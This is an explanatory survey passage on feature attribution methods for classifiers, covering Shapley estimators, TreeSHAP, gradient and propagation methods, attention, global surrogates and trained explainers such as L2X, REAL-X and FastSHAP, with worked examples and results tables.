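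All these methods fix their sampling scheme in advance. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a method of the same name that uses the results so far to choose the masks that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. Averaged over 14 tasks, it had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 runs and sometimes needed only about half as many runs as OddSHAP. But choosing the masks takes about a minute for 2,048 runs and a quarter of an hour for 8,192 on the larger tasks. ShapleyOG therefore saves time when one run of the classifier takes a tenth of a second or more, while at a hundredth of a second OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner. Trained explainers such as FastSHAP instead do most of the computation in advance.

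### TreeSHAP

Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP explains decision trees without sampling. To run a tree when some features are unknown, it follows the input's branch at each split on a known feature. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that took it. Repeating this for every set of features would take far too long, so TreeSHAP goes down the tree once and tracks what share of the sets of each size reaches each leaf. It could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

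Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, describe this "path-dependent" version as the most widely used, but note that it can explain equivalent trees differently. For example, suppose two columns, x1 and x2, are each 1 half the time and agree in 80% of records, and a tree returns 1 only if both are 1. For the record (1, 1), a tree that splits on x1 first gives x1 a score of 0.45 and x2 a score of 0.15. A tree that splits on x2 first computes the same function but swaps the scores, because the record counts below the first split reflect the correlation between the columns, while those at the first split don't. An alternative version averages over an explicit set of background records. It is slower, but it gives marginal values that don't depend on how the tree is arranged.

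Wettenstein and colleagues also made the path-dependent version faster. Suppose every other feature is present with probability p. In the three-feature example, x1 then adds 3p on average, the same expression as LIME's coefficient. Averaging this over p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value of 1.5. For trees, eight well-chosen values of p are enough to compute this average to machine precision. On ordinary processors the new method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP, and the developers of XGBoost, a popular library for tree models, have merged it into their code. On graphics processors, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) was faster still in 17 of 18 tests.

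### Removing words

One can remove a word from a text by deleting it, replacing it with a neutral token or, if the classifier only counts words, setting its count to zero. Each method defines a different value function. Most of the altered texts are unlike anything people write, so the objection about impossible records also applies here.

Text length is another problem. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *CafGa* that the SHAP library's KernelSHAP draws at most 2n + 2,048 masks by default. For a 300-word text, that is a tiny fraction of the possible masks. Grouping the words into 12 spans raises the fraction to about half.

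The tool CafGa lets users choose spans of text and then deletes whole spans. In one example, a customer won't eat raw meat, and GPT-4o-mini declines to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scoring whole sentences identified the two that mattered but not the phrases within them. After the user made phrases such as "signature and only dish" separate spans, a measure of how quickly the answer changes as the top-ranked spans are deleted rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

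PartitionSHAP, part of the SHAP library, automatically arranges words in a hierarchy of nested groups. It divides the credit between the largest groups, then divides each group's share among its parts. This saves many runs of the model, but each word's credit then depends on the hierarchy. Suppose three words add 3 to the model's score, but only if all of them are present. Ordinary Shapley values give each word 1. If the hierarchy pairs the first two words, the pair and the third word each get 1.5, so each word in the pair gets 0.75.

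Boyle and colleagues asked four experts to compare explanations from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP, with explanations based on groups that people had made. MExGen splits the highest-scoring passages into smaller units. The experts preferred the explanations based on human-made groups in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28%, and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. The study was very small and tested which explanations people find helpful, and a helpful explanation can still misrepresent the model.

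### Scores that mislead

A Shapley value can also mislead someone who wants to change a model's output. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 and the average output is also 0. Somebody with x = 1 has an output of 2, so the feature's score is +2. Raising x would lower the output, since 2 is the maximum, but the positive score might lead that person to expect an increase.

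Huang and Marques-Silva raise a more basic objection, based on formal logic. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one minimal rule, which is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction and would stop doing so if any one of them were left out. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones, and that relevant features can have a Shapley value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this misranking can occur in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

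An invented loan rule shows how this can happen. The lender approves anyone without debt, and anyone who has an income, a permanent job and a guarantor. All sixteen combinations of these four features are equally common. Suppose an applicant has debt but meets the other three conditions. Those three guarantee approval, so debt is irrelevant in the logical sense. Yet the Shapley values are about 0.23 for each of the three and −0.27 for debt, which is the largest in magnitude.

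That score seems defensible, because 56% of all applicants get approval but only 12.5% of those with debt do. Debt counts against the applicant, even though the other three conditions outweigh it. A minimal rule lists facts that are enough to guarantee the result, while a Shapley value measures how each fact moves the expected output, so a feature can matter for one and not the other.

A score of zero for a relevant feature is harder to defend. Take a classifier that returns x2 if x1 is 1 and x3 if x1 is 0, with all combinations equally common. For the record (1, 1, 1), "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" is a minimal rule, so x1 is relevant. Learning x1 raises the expected output by 1/4 if only x2 is known, lowers it by 1/4 if only x3 is known, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Its Shapley value is therefore zero, although x1 determines which of the other columns the classifier uses. The dummy axiom guarantees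 that an unused feature gets zero, but not that every feature with a score of zero is unused, so a rule that discards low-scoring features could remove one the classifier uses. Nobody yet knows how often real classifiers behave like this, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the question to future research.

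## Gradients, propagated scores and attention

Most of the methods in the last two sections run the classifier on altered inputs and look only at its outputs. Anyone with access to the inside of a neural network can use a method that needs less computation. The network computes its score in layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. The most common activation function, ReLU, returns the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Working backwards through these steps gives the slope of the score with respect to every feature in a single pass, whereas occlusion needs one run per feature.

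### Slopes at the input

The gradient is the list of these slopes:

gradient of feature i = ∂f/∂xi

For the three-feature function, f = x1²·x2 + 2·x3, the slopes are 2·x1·x2, x1² and 2. At (1, 3, 0.9) the gradient is therefore (6, 1, 2), so raising x1 by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.06. As with a linear model's weights, multiplying by the feature's value removes the dependence on units:

gradient times input = xi · ∂f/∂xi

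This gives (6, 3, 1.8). Each value estimates how far the score would fall if its feature dropped to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant. The estimate is exact for x2 and x3, but for x1 it is twice the true fall of 3, because the slope shrinks as x1 does.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the sums put into two investments. The gradient ranks the second investment first, because each extra euro put there becomes €10. But if the investor put €100,000 into the first and €1,000 into the second, gradient times input attributes €105,000 to the first and €10,000 to the second. The gradient is useful for deciding where to put the next euro, and gradient times input for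 explaining where the capital came from.

In deep networks the slope can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. SmoothGrad therefore averages it over many noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad of feature i = average of ∂f/∂xi at x + noise

The noise is usually normally distributed with standard deviation σ. In the example, the average slopes are 6, 1 + σ² and 2, so x2 ranks above x3 once σ exceeds 1. Sarpong and Commey point out that this average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the classifier. Some implementations instead average the absolute values of the slopes, which does not give the gradient of any model.

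### Adding up slopes along a path

A feature can matter even where the gradient with respect to it is zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give the example of a network that returns x1 + x2 up to a maximum of 1. At (1, 1), a small change to either input leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero. Occlusion also gives zero because, as in the OR example, either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1.

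Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by averaging the slope over the whole straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. They called the method Integrated Gradients:

IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi( x′ + α·(x − x′) ) dα

In the network with a maximum of 1, both slopes are 1 on the first half of the line from (0, 0) and 0 on the second half. Each input gets 1/2, and the two attributions add up to the full score.

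In the three-feature example, the point a fraction α of the way from the zero baseline to the input is (α, 3α, 0.9α), where the slopes are 6α², α² and 2. Their averages along the line are 2, 1/3 and 2. Multiplying these by the feature values 1, 3 and 0.9 gives the attributions (2, 1, 1.8).

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 | How fast does the score change as this feature changes? |
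| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 6 | 1.25 | 2 | 9.25 | How fast does it change on average nearby? |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 3 | 1.8 | 10.8 | How far would the score fall at the current slope if this feature went to zero? |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | How much of the rise from the baseline comes from this feature, if all features move together? |

Only the Integrated Gradients scores sum to the output of 4.8. In general, they sum to the output minus the baseline output. This property is called completeness and is the same as efficiency for Shapley values.

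Shapley values also divide the 4.8 exactly, but they rank x3 first, while Integrated Gradients ranks x1 first. The Shapley calculation uses only the eight combinations in which each feature has either its full value or its baseline value. Since x1 is 1 or 0 in all of them, squaring it makes no difference. Integrated Gradients also uses points in between, where squaring x1 changes the result, so it gives x1 twice as much as x2.

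For min(x1, x2), the smaller of two inputs, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit at (1, 3) to x1, because x1 is smaller along the entire straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with the same role and the same values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives Integrated Gradients from several other sets of properties.

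Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, typically between 20 and 300. With 20 evenly spaced points ending at the input, the example gives (2.15, 1.08, 1.8), which sums to 5.03 and is nearly 5% too high. Comparing this sum with the true difference easily shows whether more points are needed. A single point at the input gives gradient times input.

The baseline matters as much here as it did for Shapley values, and a baseline of (1, 0, 0) again gives scores of (0, 3, 1.8). *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) found on simulated data that a feature with a high score under one baseline can look irrelevant under another. Expected Gradients avoids choosing one baseline by averaging over many drawn from the data, so its scores sum to the difference between the model's prediction and its average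 prediction.

### Trees and categories

Gradient methods don't work on random forests or boosted trees. A tree's output is flat between its splits, so the gradient is zero there and undefined at the splits. Suppose a tree returns 0.2 for incomes up to 30,000 and 0.6 above that. For an income of 40,000 the gradient is zero. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 20,000 also gives zero, although the score rises by 0.4, because the whole rise happens at one point and the gradient is zero everywhere else on the path. The proof of completeness doesn't cover this case because it requires a continuous function. TreeSHAP and other removal methods don't have this problem because they compare outputs instead of gradients.

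A neural network trained on a table has gradients, but a column such as marital status has no values between "single" and "married". Networks usually receive such a column as a vector of zeros and ones, so a straight path from one category to another passes through mixtures of categories that no real person has.

### Passing the score backwards

Propagation methods replace slopes with other rules for working back through the layers. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, runs the network on the input and on a baseline, then explains the difference at each unit. In a weighted sum, each input contributes its weight times its change from the baseline. At an activation function, the Rescale rule uses the ratio

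multiplier = change in output / change in input

These multipliers combine from layer to layer the way slopes do. The network with a maximum of 1 can compute its score as 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), 1 − x1 − x2 falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is 1/2. Each input again gets 1/2, without the many gradient calculations that Integrated Gradients needs.

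For min(x1, x2), Rescale assigns the whole attribution to the smaller input, as Integrated Gradients does. A second rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive and negative changes at each unit and averages over the two orders in which they can be added. Here it gives each input half, as the Shapley value does.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score itself, which it calls the relevance of the output unit. It then divides each unit's relevance among that unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

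Ri = Σj [ xi·wij / (zj + ε) ] · Rj

Here wij is the weight from unit i to unit j, and zj is unit j's total, including its bias. The small number ε, which takes the sign of zj, prevents division by zero. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the biases and ε absorb. This property is called conservation. Other versions of LRP weight positive and negative contributions differently, and one discards the negative ones.

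Ancona and colleagues proved that these methods are closely related to gradient times input. LRP with the rule above differs only in replacing the slope of each activation function with its output divided by its input. For ReLU the two are equal, so LRP and gradient times input give the same scores. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) also derives this result. If a ReLU network has no biases, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives these scores too. Integrated Gradients also gives them, because the slopes are constant along the line from zero to the input. Agreement among the four methods on such a network is not evidence of faithfulness, because they all perform the same calculation.

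With other activation functions, the methods give different scores. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, returns 0.5 for an input of 0. At an input of 0.01, its output divided by its input is about 50, while its slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that with the sigmoid, LRP concentrated its scores on a few features and gave no meaningful attribution.

DeepLIFT and LRP can also give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues build two networks that both return max(0, x1 − 1 − x2) for non-negative inputs. One subtracts the 1 in its first layer and the other in its second. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives (2, −1) for the first network and (1.5, −0.5) for the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because it depends only on the function's slopes. This example shows that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule depends on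 the implementation, although Sarpong and Commey list it as independent.

### From vectors to words

For text, gradient methods return hundreds of scores per token, one for each number in its embedding. Two common ways to combine them are to add them up or to take their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

Suppose that embeddings have two numbers and that Integrated Gradients gives these scores for three words:

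| Word | Scores | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | +0.9, −0.8 | 0.1 | 1.20 |
| superb | +0.3, +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| never | −0.6, +0.1 | −0.5 | 0.61 |

The sum shows that "superb" raises the score most and "film" hardly affects it. The norm ranks "film" first and "superb" last, and it doesn't show that "never" lowers the score.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, summing over the embedding's dimensions is the better choice. The sum preserves completeness and, unlike the norm of these products, doesn't depend on the arbitrary directions of the embedding's axes. For the plain gradient, the norm has a clear meaning as the steepest slope in any direction away from the word, but most of those directions don't lead to another word.

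The choice of baseline is also less obvious for text than for tabular data. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they acknowledge that this is not a valid input to a text network. Using this baseline, they found that a question classifier treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

The alternatives are tokens from the model's vocabulary. The padding token fills up short texts, but models usually ignore it, so its embedding may have had little training. The mask token stands for a hidden word that the model predicts, so it may not be neutral for a classifier.

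The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a word's attribution. Suppose a classifier's score is linear in the embeddings, and a word's embedding adds 0.3 to the score while the mask token's adds 0.5. The word's attribution is then +0.3 against an all-zeros baseline and −0.2 against the mask token.

With any of these baselines, the straight path passes through points between embeddings that correspond to no word. All the word embeddings change together, so every intermediate input consists entirely of such points. The attribution is therefore computed from the classifier's gradients at inputs unlike any in its training data.

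Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested whether attribution methods favour certain tokens regardless of the task. They trained classifiers on random sequences of 20 periods and commas with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. For ModernBERT, a recent language model, the plain gradient most often ranked the start of the text as the most important position. Integrated Gradients' top-ranked positions were spread more evenly, but it was biased towards periods over commas. Both methods explained the same models, so the difference between them must come from the methods, though some of the bias in each may reflect quirks of the trained models.

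### Attention weights

Attention is the step in which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, combines information from different tokens. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with every token's key and converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1, using a function called softmax. The token's new representation is the weighted sum of all the values:

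A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d)

O = A·V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the dimension of a key, and A holds the attention weights. These weights are appealing as an attribution because the network has already computed them and they seem to show which words it uses.

Transformers produce many sets of attention weights. BERT-base, a common model for text classification, has 12 layers with 12 sets each. In the later layers, each position already holds a mixture of several words, so the weight on a position doesn't measure attention to the word originally there alone. Attention rollout multiplies the layers' weights to trace attention from the last layer back to the input.

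A high attention weight also doesn't imply a large direct contribution to the score. Suppose a token's attention weights are 0.9 on word A and 0.1 on word B, and the score would be 0.1 with all the weight on A and 5 with all of it on B. The score is then 0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59, most of it from B. Deleting A shifts all the weight to B and raises the score to 5, so A's main effect is to keep the score low by taking weight from B.

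Attention weights can't show that a token counts against a class, because they are never negative. They are also the same whichever class is being explained, and they leave out the value vectors and the layers between attention steps. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that language models store factual knowledge in those layers. Researchers still disagree about when comparing attention with other attributions is a fair test of attention.

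### Relevance through a transformer

LRP can include the parts of a transformer that attention weights leave out, but its standard rules don't suit all of them. One difficulty is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged. Gradient times input therefore sums to zero across the vector, and relevance passed back this way disappears. Another difficulty is that attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

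*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and layer normalisation as the main reasons why plain gradients explain transformers badly. Its method, known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance back only through the values. Achtibat and colleagues objected that this ignores how the input determines the weights. Their AttnLRP splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors and passes it through layer normalisation unchanged. For softmax it uses

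Ri = xi · ( R′i − si · Σj R′j )

where xi is an input to softmax, si is the matching output, and R′ is the relevance that arrives from the layer above. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP can run as gradient times input with modified nonlinear layers, which makes it fast.

A weakness of the equal split is that the same function can get different attributions depending on the order in which the network multiplies its inputs. In the three-feature example, if the network computes x1²·x2 as (x1·x1)·x2, half of the 3 goes to x2 and the attribution is (1.5, 1.5, 1.8). If it computes x1·(x1·x2), a quarter goes to x2 and the attribution is (2.25, 0.75, 1.8), so the top feature changes from x3 to x1. Treating x1² as a constant attention weight, as CP-LRP would, gives (0, 3, 1.8).

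*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proved that AttnLRP can give different scores to models that compute the same function. The paper confirmed this on two small image classifiers that differed only in the order of their computations. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79, while Integrated Gradients gave identical scores.

They also compared four methods on BERT classifiers for two sets of film reviews, SST and IMDB. The table gives each method's average correlation with single-token occlusion and its deletion margin. The margin is how much higher the output stays when the lowest-ranked tokens are deleted first than when the highest-ranked ones are. Margins are comparable only within a column.

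| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Margin, SST | Margin, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

You et al. attribute CP-LRP's advantage on SST to the fact that it skips the softmax step, which seems to do the most damage in the middle and later layers. But occlusion is a questionable standard, as the OR example showed, and the deletion margins don't consistently favour either version of LRP. Both measures still put the two versions well ahead of rollout and Integrated Gradients.

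Later work has extended the rules to more parts of the network and more architectures. *Revisiting LRP* assigns relevance to positional encoding, which gives a transformer each token's position. Earlier rules left this relevance out, which broke conservation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to basic mathematical operations instead of whole layers, which makes it easier to apply LRP to a new architecture. *HiLRP* (2026), a paper on image models, reports that AttnLRP conserves relevance only in transformers where every token can attend to every other. Conservation is a useful check for lost relevance, but it doesn't determine how to divide the score among features. In the three-feature example, both ways of computing x1²·x2 conserve the full 4.8 but rank different features first.

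## Training an explainer for the whole classifier

The methods so far start afresh with every input. KernelSHAP, for example, may run the classifier thousands of times to explain each prediction. The alternative is to train one explainer on many inputs and use it for all of them. This explainer can be a readable model that imitates the classifier, or a neural network that returns attributions directly.

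### Global surrogates

A global surrogate is a readable model that imitates the classifier over a whole dataset. The analyst runs the classifier on a set of records, fits the surrogate to its outputs instead of the true labels, and measures fidelity on records held out of the fit. According to *Annexe 3*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the surrogate is often a decision tree or a rule list, which is an ordered series of if-then rules. It can also be an additive model, which adds up one curve per feature.

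For labels, fidelity is the share of records on which the surrogate and the classifier agree. For scores it is usually

R² = 1 − Σ(g(x) − f(x))² / Σ(f(x) − average of f)²

where f is the classifier's score and g the surrogate's. R² has a built-in comparison with a surrogate that always returns the average score. The share of matching labels has none, so if a fraud detector clears 95% of payments, a surrogate that clears every payment has 95% fidelity and explains nothing.

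In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an early global surrogate that turns a neural network into a decision tree. Ordinary tree learning runs short of data near the bottom of the tree because every split divides the remaining examples. TREPAN generates new examples and labels them with the network, so it can consider at least 1,000 before each split. It draws each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data, within the limits set by earlier splits. A split can also combine conditions, such as "at least two of these three hold".

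TREPAN always expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that receives 20% of inputs and matches the network on 70% of them gets 0.06. One that receives 5% and matches on only 40% gets 0.03, so it has to wait. With at most 15 splits per tree, it may wait forever.

The table gives Craven and Shavlik's results on test data. C4.5 is a standard tree learner that they trained on the true labels.

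| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, but accuracy doesn't measure fidelity, which is how often a tree's predictions match the network's. On the promoter data, the predictions differed for 14.3% of the examples, and the two accuracies imply that the tree was correct in roughly two fifths of those cases. Correcting the network's mistakes makes the tree more accurate but less faithful as an explanation of the network.

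An additive surrogate has a further limit, which the three-feature function f = x1²·x2 + 2·x3 makes visible. Suppose the three columns are independent, and let a be the average of x1² and b the average of x2. The closest additive model is then

g = b·x1² + a·x2 − a·b + 2·x3

With a = 0.25 and an average of 0.4 for x3, the contributions at (1, 3, 0.9), measured from the average, depend on b. If b is 2, they are 1.5, 0.25 and 1, so x1 ranks first. If b is 1, they are 0.75, 0.5 and 1, so x3 ranks first. The classifier and the input are the same in both cases, and only the other records differ. The true score is 4.8, but the surrogate returns 4.05 when b is 2 and 3.3 when b is 1.

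### What average fidelity hides

Suppose a lender's classifier scores 1,000 applicants, of whom 950 are employees and 50 are self-employed. It approves the half of the employees who earn more than 30,000 and refuses all the self-employed applicants, although they all earn more than 30,000 too. A surrogate tree with a single split will use income, because "approve above 30,000" matches the classifier on every employee. The tree's fidelity is 95%, but it mispredicts the classifier's decision for every self-employed applicant, and its explanation leaves out employment status.

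The damage is worse if somebody uses the surrogate to check for bias. The classifier approves 50% of employees and none of the self-employed. The surrogate approves 50% and 100%, so an auditor would conclude that the lender favours the self-employed. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove that in general the gap in approval rates changes by exactly the difference between the two groups' average errors. Here that difference is 100 points, so the gap changes from −50 to +50.

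Real cases are milder, though some are still serious. Balagopalan and colleagues fitted additive models and small trees to two classifiers on each of four datasets. The largest gap came from a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam. For the worst-served racial group, the additive model's fidelity was 13.5 points below average and the tree's was 11.5 points below. On the other three datasets, no group fell more than 1.5 points below average. LIME also had a gap of 21.4 points on the law-school data. Giving each group equal weight when training the trees didn't reliably help, and the worst-served group was not always the smallest. It therefore makes sense to report fidelity for each group, especially when choosing between classifiers by how well a surrogate fits them.

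### Networks that choose features

The explainer can also be a network that reads an input and picks out the features that matter. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, proposed L2X, which picks a fixed number k of them. A selector network reads the whole input and gives every feature a weight. A second network, the predictor, sees only the k selected features, with zeros in place of the rest, and tries to reproduce the classifier's output. Training adjusts both networks together to maximise the average of

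Σ P(y | x) · log Q(y | selected features)

The sum is over the classes y, P is the classifier's probability and Q is the predictor's. The aim is to find the k features that have the most mutual information with the output, which are the ones that most reduce uncertainty about it. A yes-or-no choice of features has no gradient to train on, so during training L2X replaces it with random weights close to 0 or 1.

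Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a film-review classifier, with k set to 10 and reviews that averaged 231 words. When they blanked out all but the ten selected words, the classifier gave the same label for over 90% of reviews. People who saw only those words agreed with the classifier's label 84.4% of the time, slightly more often than people who read the full review. L2X explains an input in one pass through the selector. On synthetic data, it explained 10,000 inputs much faster than LIME or KernelSHAP, even with training time included.

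A fixed k is awkward, because one review may turn on a single word and another on a dozen. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number vary. Their selector gives each feature a probability of selection, and the quantity to maximise becomes

log Q(y | selected features) − λ · (number of selected features)

A larger λ gives shorter explanations. A third network makes training less noisy without changing its goal. Neither L2X nor INVASE shows whether a selected feature raises or lowers the output.

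### When the choice gives away the label

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that L2X's objective matches its aim only if the predictor returns the true distribution of the output given the selected features. Joint training does nothing to enforce this. For example, a classifier might sort news articles into sport, politics and business. The selector reads the whole article, so it could work out the topic and then select the first word for sport, the second for politics and the third for business. The predictor would learn that a visible second word means politics, whatever the word is. Fidelity would reach 100%, even though the explanations would consist of words like "the" and "on".

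Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training with a penalty per feature favours this. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution never selects more than one feature. In their experiments on images of handwritten digits, L2X got 96.0% of labels right from a single pixel. These tests used the true label as the target, but the argument is the same for a classifier's output.

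The second fault they identified concerns features that decide which others matter. In the earlier example, the classifier returns x2 if x1 is 1 and x3 if x1 is 0. The selector can pick x2 in the first case and x3 in the second, and the predictor will always be right if it returns the value it sees. The explanations then never include x1, although it affects how the classifier treats every record.

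High fidelity therefore proves nothing when the selector and predictor were trained together. Fitting a new predictor to the selected features doesn't reveal the problem, because the new predictor can learn the same code. The film-review result is better evidence, since the original classifier had never learned a code. But that classifier had to judge reviews with nearly every word missing, which were very unlike its training data.

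Jethani and colleagues fix this by training the predictor on random selections that keep each feature with probability 1/2. The choice of features then carries no information during training, so the predictor has to learn from their values. EVAL-X is a separate evaluator that uses such a predictor to test the selections of any method. REAL-X is an explainer that trains its selector using the same kind of predictor, with a penalty λ for each selected feature.

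Suppose all combinations are equally common. For the record (1, 1, 0) in the example above, such a predictor gives the correct output a probability of 3/4 when given only x2, and 1 when also given x1. REAL-X therefore selects x1 as well whenever λ is below −ln(3/4), or about 0.29.

The table compares the methods on the digits in its first two columns of numbers, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The other two columns give ranges over three synthetic datasets in which one column, the switch, determines which other columns matter. BASE-X is a jointly trained version of REAL-X.

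| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X | Switch selected | Selections that are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 24–62% | 19–22% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 38–47% | 1–3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 25–35% | 1–2% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 100% | 3–11% |

BASE-X does about as badly as INVASE, so the improvement comes from the separate training rather than REAL-X's other technical choices. The tradeoff is that REAL-X makes more irrelevant selections than INVASE. Like the others, it explains an input in one pass. Two radiologists who ranked the four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays almost always put REAL-X first, though that is weak evidence of faithfulness.

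This repair is limited because the selector still reads the whole input before it chooses words. If a review mixes praise and complaints, the selector can predict "negative" first and then select only complaints. Those words do predict the label, so EVAL-X would score them highly even if the classifier relied on something else.

### FastSHAP

FastSHAP returns a signed score for every feature. It comes from several of the same researchers, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*. Its network takes an input and returns an estimated Shapley value φi for each feature and class. Computing exact Shapley values to train on would be far too slow, so the loss uses KernelSHAP's regression instead:

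( v(S) − v(none) − Σ φi )²

Here v is the value function, and the sum runs over the features in the set S. KernelSHAP minimises this expression separately for each input. FastSHAP averages it over many inputs, with random sets S drawn according to KernelSHAP's weights, and trains one network to minimise the average.

A correction makes the scores add up to the required total by dividing any shortfall equally among the features. In the three-feature example, if the network returns (1.4, 1.3, 1.8), the scores are 0.3 short of 4.8, and the correction gives (1.5, 1.4, 1.9). This always brings the scores as a whole closer to the true Shapley values, here (1.5, 1.5, 1.8), although x3's score was exact before and is now 0.1 too high.

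The loss is a poor guide to how accurate the network is. For this input, the loss averaged over the six possible sets is 1.5 even at the exact Shapley values, because no additive surrogate fits the interaction. The scores (2, 1, 1.8), which put x1 first instead of x3, have a loss of 1.67. A loss of 1.67 could mean either that the ranking is wrong or that the classifier has stronger interactions.

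Jethani and colleagues therefore compared FastSHAP with KernelSHAP that had been run until it converged. On three tables with 12 to 96 features, the original KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 classifier runs per input to match FastSHAP's single pass, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. Newer estimators such as OddSHAP would probably match FastSHAP with fewer runs.

Training an explainer saves time if enough inputs need explaining. On one set of small images, training FastSHAP took nearly 12 hours, after which it produced 1,000 explanations in about two seconds, compared with seven and a half hours for KernelSHAP. By these figures, FastSHAP saves time after about 1,500 images, and on a second image set after about 135.

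### Explainers for text

Long texts need an enormous number of masks, which makes a trained explainer attractive. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, first measured how unstable sampling is. They ran KernelSHAP five times on the same Yelp reviews, using 200 masks and a different random seed each time. Across all pairs of runs, the Spearman correlation between word rankings (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) averaged only 0.16, and two runs shared about one of their top five words on average. Permutation sampling with 25 random orderings was much more stable, at 0.84, but took three minutes per review on a fast graphics processor.

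Yang and colleagues trained a BERT network to predict these slow scores for every token. The table shows how well several methods' rankings correlate with the slow scores on Yelp and on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 0.51 | 0.60 |
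| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Trained BERT explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Permutation sampling, run again | 0.84 | 0.75 |

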